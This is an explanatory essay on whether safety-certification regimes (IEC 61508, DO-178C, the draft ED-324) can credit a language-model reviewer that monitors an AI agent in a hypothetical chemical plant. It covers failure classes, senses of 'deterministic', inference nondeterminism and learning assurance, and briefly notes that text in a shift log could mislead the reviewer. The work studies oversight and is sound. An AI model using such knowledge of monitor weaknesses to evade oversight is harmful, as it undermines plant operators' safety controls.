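# Can safety certification built on determinism accept learned monitors for AI agents?

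## Certification, integrity levels and the oversight of AI agents

Safety certification is a formal judgement, by someone other than the builder, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft, railway signals and the shutdown systems of chemical plants need some form of it before they enter service. The standards behind it were developed around software that people write by hand from a specification. An engineer states what the program must do, a programmer writes it, and an inspector can trace each piece of code back to a requirement.

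AI agents fit this arrangement badly. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software by sending commands, changing settings or filing orders. Today it is usually built on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Companies that run agents increasingly add checks on them, and some of those checks are language models too. Whether a certifier could count such a check towards the safety of a plant or an aircraft depends on who the certifier is and what their grades measure.

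### Who certifies

In aviation, the applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to show that a design complies with the regulations, and the regulator then decides whether it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to show this and leaves applicants free to propose others. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) similarly lets an applicant depart from DO-178, the usual avionics software standard, if the alternative gives an equivalent level of safety and the agency approves it. These provisions leave room, at least in principle, for unfamiliar kinds of evidence. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* still places responsibility on the system designer and the AI developer, not on the software.

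Industrial plants divide the work among more parties. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and which covers all kinds of electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Lundteigen (2026) describes each party's role in the university text *Functional Safety*. The maker of a component, such as a safety controller, takes it to an independent certifier like exida or one of the German TÜV companies. The plant owner, or an engineering firm working for the owner, builds certified parts into a complete system under IEC 61511, the companion standard for process plants. Before start-up, an assessment team, often from an outside company, spot-checks the hazard study, requirements and training records, and questions the people responsible. Assessors return periodically, for example every five years, for as long as the plant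 runs.

European railways have their own standards (EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129), which use the same scale of levels. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and, in Lundteigen's reading, does not permit AI. The next edition is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508*.

### From a hazard to a level

The process starts with a hazard study. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen if some quantity were higher or lower than intended, or absent, such as high pressure in a vessel or no flow in a pipe. Where a deviation could hurt someone, they estimate how often it would arise and compare the risk with what the company or the authorities will tolerate. The difference is the risk reduction they need, which they divide among protective measures. A safety function is a measure that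 protects against one particular hazard by bringing the plant to a safe state or keeping it there.

Lundteigen works this through for a tank. Once a year the outlet valve closes unexpectedly and the pressure climbs towards an explosion. The tolerable frequency is once in a thousand years, so the protection as a whole has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve supplies a factor of 10. An electronic function that measures the pressure and shuts the inlet supplies the other 100, which means that it may fail at most once in every hundred occasions when the plant needs it. That fraction is its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. The arithmetic is

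1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

and it holds only if the two measures fail independently of each other.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. If a function is needed less than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range for its probability of failure on demand (pfd). If it is needed more often, or runs continuously as part of normal operation, each level corresponds to a range for its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

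| SIL | pfd (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 up to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 up to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 up to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 up to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's electronic function, at 0.01, is exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. The limits in the two columns are more similar than they look. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten will fail about once in 88,000 hours, which is also roughly the weak end of SIL 1 in the right-hand column. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, but railway signalling has many SIL 4 functions because a railway has little else to reduce the risk.

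A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, and never to one part of it. The draft third edition, which BSI, the British standards body, has released for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps this rule. A supplier can apply the standard to a part but gets no final SIL for it. So nobody could sell a "SIL 2 language model" in the strict sense. Someone would have to name the safety function the model serves and show that the whole chain reaches SIL 2.

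Analysts give very little credit in these calculations to the plant's ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures and flows where the operators want them. According to Lundteigen, they may assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no lower than 0.1 for it, because a lower value would put it on a par with a proper safety function. If the control system itself caused the trouble, they may give it no credit.

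### The avionics levels

In aviation, the FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by how severe their consequences could be, and sets a maximum probability for each. DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, has five matching development assurance levels (DALs), from E up to A. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, explains that the level depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. The last column of the table below, taken from the software vendor Ansys' guide *What is DO-178C*, shows the number of objectives a developer has to meet at each level.

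| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
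| D | Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B and is stricter mainly because it requires more independence. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

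The probabilities in the table apply to events on the aircraft, while the objectives apply to how a team develops the software. DO-178C contains no formula for converting one into the other, so the top row does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Random and systematic failure

The reason is the distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part degrades, such as when a sensor drifts, a relay sticks or a valve corrodes. In a 2018 mailing-list thread, *Systematic and random error in systems*, the system safety specialist Peter Ladkin glossed the term as "your kit breaks". Any other failure of a safety-related system is systematic, which IEC 61508 defines as related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or the like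 can remove. The boundary is not always clear. Replying in the same thread, Morgan (2018) found the definitions "more than a little mystifying" and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

Engineers can quantify wear because they can count the failures it causes. If a device suffers one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, on average, and technicians test it fully once a year, its average pfd is about half the failure rate times the test interval, or 0.0044, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Testing twice a year halves the pfd. For makers who want to base the failure rate on field experience, Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and an upgrade during that time can invalidate the data.

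Software does not wear out, but it can contain mistakes. Suppose a programmer types 180 degrees into a shutdown routine where the specification has 108. Every copy of the routine will fail whenever the temperature is between those two numbers and work at all other temperatures. Adding a second identical controller does not help, because it has the same mistake. How often this affects the plant depends on how often the temperature enters that range, and nobody knew the mistake was there. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* reports that the standards committee included random failures in the probability calculation but left out systematic ones like this, because it thought a design change could fix a systematic fault permanently.

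Standards use development effort in place of the missing number. A SIL 3 function must meet stricter requirements for software design, coding and checking than a SIL 1 function. IEC 61508, for instance, highly recommends automated checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no recommendation on it at SIL 1 and 2. ABB, which makes safety controllers, bars its customers from using loops in one of its programming languages when they write safety functions. The FAA's reasoning is similar. Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by exhaustive testing, but a complex system has too many states to try, so applicants may instead use development assurance. This is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with a rigour that rises with the severity of the possible harm.

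The current debate over learned monitors resembles an earlier one about software. When programmable controllers reached the market in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in shutdown systems at all. Lundteigen recalls that relays were easy to understand and verify, whereas software was opaque, easy to alter, and could contain a fault that went unnoticed for years. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to make the controllers acceptable despite these concerns.

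It is hard to establish whether this effort makes software safer. Holloway and Graydon tried to write down the argument implicit in DO-178C. At level D, the argument is that the software's requirements properly refine those of the wider system, the finished code satisfies them, and the developer followed adequate processes. For many of the steps, they could find no stated reason why meeting the listed objectives should be enough. The argument also depends on a separate safety assessment to get the system's requirements right, since code can fully satisfy a bad requirement. These findings do not make the standard wrong, and aviation's safety record supports it. But the case for conventional software rests partly on experience and agreement, so it would be odd to require a proof for learned monitors that was never required for conventional software.

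### A batch plant with an agent in it

In a hypothetical batch chemical plant, an AI agent schedules production. It can change setpoints (the target values that the control system holds), operate valves and issue maintenance work orders. In IEC 61508 terms, the agent belongs with the control system, which gets little or no credit for reducing risk.

A gate of fixed, hand-written rules, such as numeric limits and lists of permitted valves, first checks every action the agent proposes. If the action passes, it goes to a learned reviewer, a second language model that also receives recipes, alarms and the shift log. The reviewer can approve the action, block it or escalate it to a human operator, who can also stop the agent at any time. The last layer is a conventional shutdown system that has its own sensors and valves and takes no commands from the agent. Together these layers form the oversight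 stack.

The human layer also fits awkwardly into certification. The draft third edition allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but does not cover human factors in detail. The FAA considers it currently infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. Applicants who rely on the crew must show that the warning will appear, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably respond in time.

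One of the plant's hazards is a runaway reaction. Suppose a reactor's contents become unstable above 120 °C. An engineer can write a rule that makes the gate reject any setpoint above 110 °C, and test it at 109, 110 and 111 °C. The shutdown system can use its own thermometer and cut the heating at 115 °C. If either check goes wrong, an investigator can look for a broken part or a mistake in a few lines of logic.

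The other hazard is opening a valve on a line that people are working on. A crew has taken a transfer line apart to replace a gasket, and the job has run over into the next shift. The only record is a sentence in the free-text shift log: "gasket on the south transfer still out, lads back on it after break". The agent needs a route for the next batch and proposes to reopen that line. The valve is on the permitted list and every number is within limits. The shutdown system would not act, because pressure and temperature would stay normal until solvent reached the crew.

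A better-run plant would have a lock on the valve and a work permit in a database that a fixed rule could query. That is the right fix where it is available, but it depends on someone having filled in the permit, and the ILO Encyclopaedia lists incomplete or erroneous data entry by operators among the systematic faults that make safety systems fail. A rule that searched the log for the line's official tag would find nothing, because the supervisor wrote "the south transfer". The only reason to add a learned reviewer is that a language model has a fair chance of recognising that both names refer to the same line.

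The reviewer will sometimes miss the connection. No part has worn out when this happens, so under Ladkin's reading of IEC 61508 the miss is a systematic failure, which the probability calculation excludes. Yet there is no mistyped number to find and correct, and the reviewer's miss rate is the most informative thing the plant's engineers could measure about it.

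## What "deterministic" means in safety standards

IEC 61508 uses "deterministic" to describe how a systematic failure follows from its cause. Engineers and regulators also apply the word to programs, where it has several other meanings. Someone who objects that the batch plant's learned reviewer "isn't deterministic" may mean a defect the plant can remove with more computing time, or one that nobody knows how to remove.

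### Five senses

Suppose a program takes an input x and returns an output y. Let e stand for everything else that might affect y and that the user doesn't choose, such as how busy the computer is, which random numbers come up, or whether the vendor has installed a new version. For each x, only some outputs are correct.

| Sense | Definition | Where it matters in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | For a given x, y is the same whatever e is | Tools that produce the code loaded onto an aircraft |
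| Bounded timing | The program finishes within a stated time, whatever x and e are | Worst-case execution time in DO-178C |
| Correct variation | y may change with e, but every y that can follow from x is correct | Other software tools, as the FAA read DO-178B |
| Prior specification | Written requirements settle in advance what y must be for each x, and the design traces back to them | The tracing of code to requirements in DO-178C |
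| Definite cause | Whenever a certain condition holds the program fails, and only a change to the design or procedures cures it | Systematic failure in IEC 61508 |

Repeatability and correct variation are easy to confuse, but a program can have either without the other. If the agent proposes reopening the transfer line while the crew is working on it, a reviewer that approves every time is repeatable, but someone gets hurt. A reviewer that sometimes blocks the proposal and sometimes escalates it to the operator is not repeatable, but either way the valve stays shut until a person decides. A reviewer that usually blocks the proposal but occasionally approves it has neither property.

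### The FAA's rule for tools

Regulators have discussed the word "deterministic" most carefully in connection with software tools, such as programs that generate code or run tests. Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the avionics software standard, developers had to qualify a tool if it replaced a required step and nobody checked its output. Qualifying a tool meant showing that it gave at least as much confidence as the step it replaced. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order for its own certification staff, DO-178B let developers qualify only deterministic tools.

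The FAA thought people often read this rule too strictly, as requiring the same apparent input to always produce exactly the same output. It preferred to ask whether the output could be shown to be correct. A tool counted as deterministic if every output that a given input might produce would pass an appropriate check. The FAA's order gives the example of a tool that stores the meaning of an engineer's diagrams in data tables. The output depends on the sequence of the table entries, which the user can't control. Such a tool could not qualify under the strict reading, but it might under the FAA's.

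The one exception was for tools that affect the final executable image, the machine code that goes into the aircraft. These tools had to meet the strict reading, probably because testers test one particular file, and their results would mean much less if the tool produced a slightly different file the next time.

The rule is only a precedent for a learned reviewer, because it covered tools that developers use on the ground rather than components that make decisions in operation. It does show that a major regulator was willing to call a varying output deterministic, but only if *all* the possible variations were correct. The diagram tool's variations are reorderings of the same entries, so a single argument can show that all of them are correct. The reviewer's variations may include both "block" and "approve", and a test in which 99% of verdicts are right does not meet the condition.

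The order also exempted a tool from qualification if other verification activities confirm its output. By that logic, a programmer could use code from a language model, however erratic, if the code then went through all the usual checks. A plant cannot use this exemption for the reviewer's approvals if the reviewer is the only layer that can detect the crew on the transfer line.

The 2003 text is no longer in force. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) changed other parts of the order but not the tool chapter. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), numbered 8110.49A, deleted that chapter and eleven others. The FAA explained that their topics had either moved to two advisory circulars or been dropped. Neither circular repeats the interpretation of determinism. The one on tool qualification, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA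 DO-178( )* (2017), refers developers to DO-330, a separate tool standard published with DO-178C in 2011.

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-330 sorts tools into five levels by the damage their errors could do. A code generator for level A software needs the highest level, which takes about as much work as qualifying the airborne software itself. A checker that can only miss errors usually needs the lowest, and a user can qualify it without development data from its maker. Pothon's guide does not mention determinism. DO-330 may have dropped the determinism rule, or it may have kept the rule, leaving no change to explain.

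The FAA still lets companies with established DO-178B processes, including those for qualifying tools, use them for new software. Among other conditions, the processes must have no known deficiencies and must already have produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher. EASA has a matching provision. DO-178B's requirement for deterministic tools therefore presumably still applies to some new avionics projects, although the order that contained the lenient explanation of it is no longer in effect.

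### Finishing on time

Bounded timing is a separate requirement from correctness. A flight control program that calculates the correct rudder position half a second late has failed. An FAA report on software development tools lists "deterministic timing guarantees" among the requirements for safety-critical real-time systems. DO-178C requires developers to analyse the worst-case execution time, and Pothon points out that they can do so only once the source code exists.

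The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) names three features that can make execution unpredictable: memory allocated while a program runs, processors that execute instructions out of order, and programs that compete for the same resource. A language model on a shared server constantly competes for resources. Its running time also varies with the length of its answers.

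The plant could handle most of this by conventional means, such as reserving hardware for the reviewer, limiting the length of its answers and treating a late answer as a block. A delay of a few seconds would rarely matter for an agent that schedules batches. The timeout would cause some unnecessary blocks, and none of these measures would improve the verdicts that arrive in time.

### Failures with a definite cause

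IEC 61508 uses "deterministic" to describe failures, not programs. Part 4 of the current edition defines a systematic failure as one tied "in a deterministic way" to a cause that only a modification can remove. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats this definition.

The notes to the definition, which Ladkin quotes in full in the 2018 mailing-list thread, add that repairing a system without modifying it will usually not remove the cause of the failure. They also say that an engineer can trigger the failure by simulating its cause. The definition doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the failure, so the one caused by the mistyped shutdown temperature of 180 degrees is deterministic in this sense even if nobody at the plant expected it.

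Other texts define the link between a failure and its cause more strictly. IEC 61511, as quoted in the blog post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, requires a pre-existing fault and a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions". An ISO technical report, quoted in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon under *Random Failure*, explains "in a deterministic way" as "with a probability equal to 1" once the conditions hold.

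A language model that chooses its words partly at random does not easily fit this definition. Suppose the reviewer reads the same shift log and the same proposal a hundred times and misses the danger three times. Under IEC 61508, the misses are systematic because no hardware has degraded, yet they do not occur with probability 1. The definition still works if we count the random numbers among the conditions, since the same numbers would lead to the same miss. This is legitimate, but the definition suits typing errors much better.

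### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. With sampling, the software then picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. Even at temperature zero, the output is not repeatable on most hosted services. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause to how servers group requests.

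Computers round each number to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. It adds another 4 and stores 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, and stores 1,240.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can compute a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which changes the last digits of the total. The scores for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

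Usually that makes no difference. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last digits can reverse their order. Each later token depends on those before it, so the two texts may differ from that point on.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a different mechanism, which many engineers had blamed, plays no part when a language model generates text. In that mechanism, cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds their results as they arrive. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gave identical results. The server as a whole also gives the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what others send.

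To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the output at that point was correct but not repeatable.

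The fix, called batch invariance, is to rewrite the model's arithmetic so that it adds the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. Three operations had to be rewritten. One was attention, which relates each token to the earlier text. The ordinary software might divide a list of 1,000 items into four pieces of 250 to suit the load at that moment. The new version always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

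### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to a smaller model on one graphics processor. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42, which is 62% slower than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that SGLang's developers built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to 34% in their widely used program for serving models. In one of their tests, ordinary serving gave as many as 18 different outputs for the same prompt in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode gave one.

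LMSYS also made sampling repeatable. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the software derives all its random choices, and the same input and seed then give the same output at any temperature.

These measurements date from September 2025, and later software has probably reduced the slowdown. SGLang's deterministic mode did not then support models that activate only part of their network for each token, a common design among large models. It also needed more work for models spread over more than two processors. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. For a plant whose reviewer judges a few hundred actions a day, even the 62% slowdown would matter little.

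The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware and software, and a new graphics processor or library version can change the results.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the five senses of "deterministic" to a frozen image classifier (one that has finished learning) on dedicated hardware and to three ways of running a language model as a reviewer.

| | Frozen image classifier | Language model at temperature zero, shared server | Same model with sampling | Hosted model that its vendor updates |
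|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Yes | Only with batch-invariant serving | Only with batch-invariant serving and a fixed seed | At best until the next update |
| Bounded timing | Yes, with suitable hardware | Needs a length limit and a timeout | Needs a length limit and a timeout | Needs a timeout on the plant's side |
| Correct variation | No: it labels some images wrongly | No: a near-tie can flip a verdict | No: one input can get both right and wrong verdicts | No: an update can introduce new errors |
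| Prior specification | No | No | No | No |
| Definite cause | The same image reproduces the error | The cause may include other users' traffic | The cause may include the random numbers | The cause may disappear with the old version |

Repeatability is less useful for the classifier than it seems. The same photograph will always get the same label, but a camera hardly ever takes exactly the same photograph twice. A slight change in the light makes a new input, and repeatability doesn't guarantee that the new input will be labeled correctly or even the same way. Likewise, no two shift logs are identical. A reviewer that passes a test on Monday will pass the same test on Tuesday, but may still miss the crew on the transfer line because Tuesday's supervisor words things differently.

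Determinism is more useful after an accident. Investigators who have the input, the seed and the exact version of the model can replay the decision and see the same miss, which is what IEC 61508's note about simulating the cause requires. They can then vary the log word by word to find out what caused the reviewer's mistake. On a shared server without batch-invariant serving, the miss might never recur. If the model is hosted and the vendor doesn't keep old versions available, the investigators might be testing a different program from the one that made the mistake.

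With a learned reviewer, removing the cause of an error is harder than reproducing the error. Correcting the 180 to 108 removes the fault, and an inspector can confirm that. Engineers can retrain the reviewer on the log it misread, and it will probably get that log right. But nobody can point to the part of the model that was at fault, or show by inspection that it will now read similar logs correctly and that the retraining did no harm elsewhere.

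### Software that nobody specified in detail

The aviation industry's committee on machine learning has described AI systems in two ways that seem to conflict. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, says the group aims to find sensible ways to certify AI systems, which "unlike other avionics software" have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee's slides for a meeting with the FAA, states that a deployed model "is software" and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified".

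If EUROCAE meant repeatability, its description does not fit the models that its standard will cover. The first issue of ED-324, still a draft, covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and these can be as repeatable as any other program. Another slide suggests a better interpretation, which is that machine learning lacks prior specification. In conventional avionics, people design the software for other people to read, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the system is for.

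The claim that a deployed model is simply correct or incorrect has a weakness too. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". So "correct" has to mean that the model meets its threshold, for example by missing no more than two dangerous actions in a hundred, and not that every output is right. Conventional software can also have known faults, and the slide allows for qualified models with open problem reports, which are records of faults not yet fixed. But unlike a problem report, which describes a particular fault, a threshold allows a number of errors without identifying any of them.

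In the notation used earlier, deterministic serving stops e from affecting the output, so each x leads to a single y, but it does not make that y correct. A plant that pays for it gets a reviewer that makes the same mistakes every time. That helps testers and investigators but does not make the crew on the transfer line any safer.

The engineers cannot supply the missing specification themselves. They can easily write the top-level requirement, that the agent must not open a line while people are working on it, but they cannot write a complete account of which sentences in a shift log mean that people are working on a line. If they could, they would put that account in the gate as a fixed rule and would not need a language model.

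## Learning assurance in avionics

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to work out what an applicant could offer in place of the missing specification. The committee and the European regulator have both settled on learning assurance, which means evidence about the data, the training and the measured performance of the trained model. This evidence has to replace the chain of documents that, in conventional avionics, links the needs of the aircraft to individual lines of code.

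### One requirement under DO-178C

Consider a simplified warning on an airliner. The system requirement is to alert the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet on approach with its landing gear up. The developers refine this in steps:

- **High-level software requirement:** turn on the warning once the height has stayed below 500 feet, with the gear not locked down, for one second.
- **Low-level requirement:** every 50 milliseconds, add one to a counter if both conditions hold, and otherwise set it to zero. Turn on the warning when the counter reaches 20.
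- **Source code:** a few lines that do exactly this.

An inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, without looking at the code. They try 499, 500 and 501 feet, or hold the conditions for 19 cycles and then for 20. Afterwards they measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which DO-178C calls structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself.

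Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", so the counter increases if the aircraft is low or the gear is up.

| Test | Height | Gear | Should the counter go up? | Does it, with "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 ft | Up | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 600 ft | Down | No | No |
| 3 | 600 ft | Up | No | Yes |
| 4 | 400 ft | Down | No | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B coverage, and the faulty program passes both tests. Level A coverage of this code needs tests 2, 3 and 4, and the program fails tests 3 and 4.

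Coverage also exposes code that meets no requirement. If a programmer left in a branch that silences the warning during maintenance, testers working from the requirements would have no reason to try it. The branch would show up as code that never ran, and someone would have to explain or remove it.

At level D, DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage. Developers still have to test the finished program against its high-level requirements, but the standard places few requirements on how they write the code. These exemptions account for much of the increase from 26 objectives at level D to 62 at level C, and they make level D the easiest level at which to introduce a component whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

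### The links that a trained network breaks

Now suppose the aircraft also has a camera and a neural network that warns the crew when a vehicle or another aircraft is on the runway ahead.

| Link | Landing gear warning | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn if low with gear up | Warn if something is on the runway |
| High-level requirement | Exact conditions for the warning | A performance target, such as the share of obstacles found in daylight within 1,500 metres |
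| Low-level requirement | Counter, limit and cycle time | None: training sets millions of numerical weights |
| Source code | Every line serves a requirement | Routine arithmetic with nothing about runways in it |
| Tests | Each boundary in the requirement | A sample of images |
| Structural coverage | Reveals untested or unwanted code | Reveals almost nothing |

The top two rows still apply, although the high-level requirement is now a rate. The chain breaks at the low-level requirements, which weakens everything below them, coverage most of all. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. If the network had learned to overlook white aircraft against snow, no unused branch would reveal the flaw.

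Zietsman quotes *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by the regulator EASA and Daedalean, a maker of machine vision for aircraft, on the underlying problem: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman attributes this partly to sampling, but the runway camera's network does not sample, and its weights still do not trace to any requirement.

### What ED-324 would put in their place

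The committee's draft standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer between it and ARP4754B, the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems. This layer is organized around the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers and assessors treat the constituent as a single unit. For the runway camera, it would include the code that crops and rescales each picture, since changing that code could alter the network's output, just as changing the weights could. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of just one.

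Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the life cycle. For the camera it would go roughly like this:

1. The developers write the constituent's requirements and lay out its architecture. They also state its operational design domain, the conditions it has to handle, such as daylight, a paved runway and visibility above some minimum.
2. They collect images, check the labels, and split the images into sets for training, validation and testing. They look for gaps, such as too few wet runways.
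3. They choose a network, train it and tune it.
4. They check that the requirements were the right ones and that the data and the trained model meet them.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, under DO-178C and its hardware equivalent, and show that it performs as well there as it did after training.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean call the learning assurance life cycle W-shaped because it has two Vs side by side. The second V exists because teams train models on powerful computers and then fit them onto much smaller ones, which can introduce small differences. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, teams can't check for these differences in individual software items, so they have to assemble the constituent and test it as a whole.

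EASA's definition of learning assurance has the same form as the older development assurance. The applicant takes planned steps to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the constituent meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and handles inputs it has not seen. The two differ in what an inspector can ask when something goes wrong. Nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves, but the inspector can ask whether the image fell within the declared conditions and whether the training data covered similar images.

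EASA also has an objective that calls for measurable bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model might do on new inputs than on the ones in its test set. The simplest bound comes from testing on N images that the team kept out of training and tuning. If they are a random sample of what the camera will meet in service, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2N).

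With 10,000 images the last term is about 0.012, so a network that got 0.5% of them wrong could have a true error rate of up to 1.7%. The condition on the sample is hard to meet. Ten thousand frames from a few landings are mostly near-duplicates, and a test set gathered in summer doesn't show how the network performs in snow. Most of the data requirements in step 2 are meant to make it believable that the sample meets the condition.

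EASA sets such objectives but does not prescribe methods for meeting them. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) tries to fill part of this gap. Using collision avoidance as an example, Werner derives a model's operational design domain step by step from a description of how people will use the system.

### Why the first issue stops at level C

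The August 2025 draft covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning, on examples labelled with the right answer, and that do not adapt in service. It applies only up to DAL C, or the equivalent levels for ground equipment in air traffic control (AL 3 and SWAL 2). Applicants must first do a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above C.

SAE International and EUROCAE present the limits as a precaution against a technology with unknown weaknesses. Ruling out learning in service removes one source of unexpected behavior, and the cap at level C limits the damage from any others. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes regulators, has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The cap reflects a lack of accepted methods, not a finding that no trained network could be good enough.

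Language models also fall outside the first issue because their training usually includes reinforcement learning, which the committee has left to a second issue. Developers first train the model to predict text, then have it try things and reward it for good results. A small classifier trained only on labelled shift logs might qualify as supervised learning, but the batch plant's reviewer would not. Information security is also out of scope, which would be a serious gap for any reviewer that reads free text, since anyone who can write in the log can try to mislead it.

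The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a collection of worked use cases to follow in mid-2027. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that the standard was still a draft in November.

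### The FAA's interest in the finished model

The FAA has a reservation about ED-324 that goes beyond its schedule. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they end up with. In meetings with industry it has described what it would want to know about a trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
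- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error in use
- how confident the applicant can be in that figure
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

The FAA expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system and then show that the deployed system meets them.

This complaint is reasonable, though slightly odd from a regulator that accepts DO-178C, which is also mostly about how developers work. But a trained network's errors, unlike a hidden typing mistake, are frequent enough to count. Where a team can measure the error rate on realistic inputs, an assessor learns more from that measurement than from a well-kept training record. The assessor still needs the record to judge whether the inputs were realistic.

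The FAA otherwise works case by case. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, keeps existing processes wherever they are adequate and starts with models that no longer learn, and with low-risk uses before higher-risk ones. Where the existing rules do not fit, the applicant and the agency negotiate an "issue paper" that sets out how the applicant will show that the product complies.

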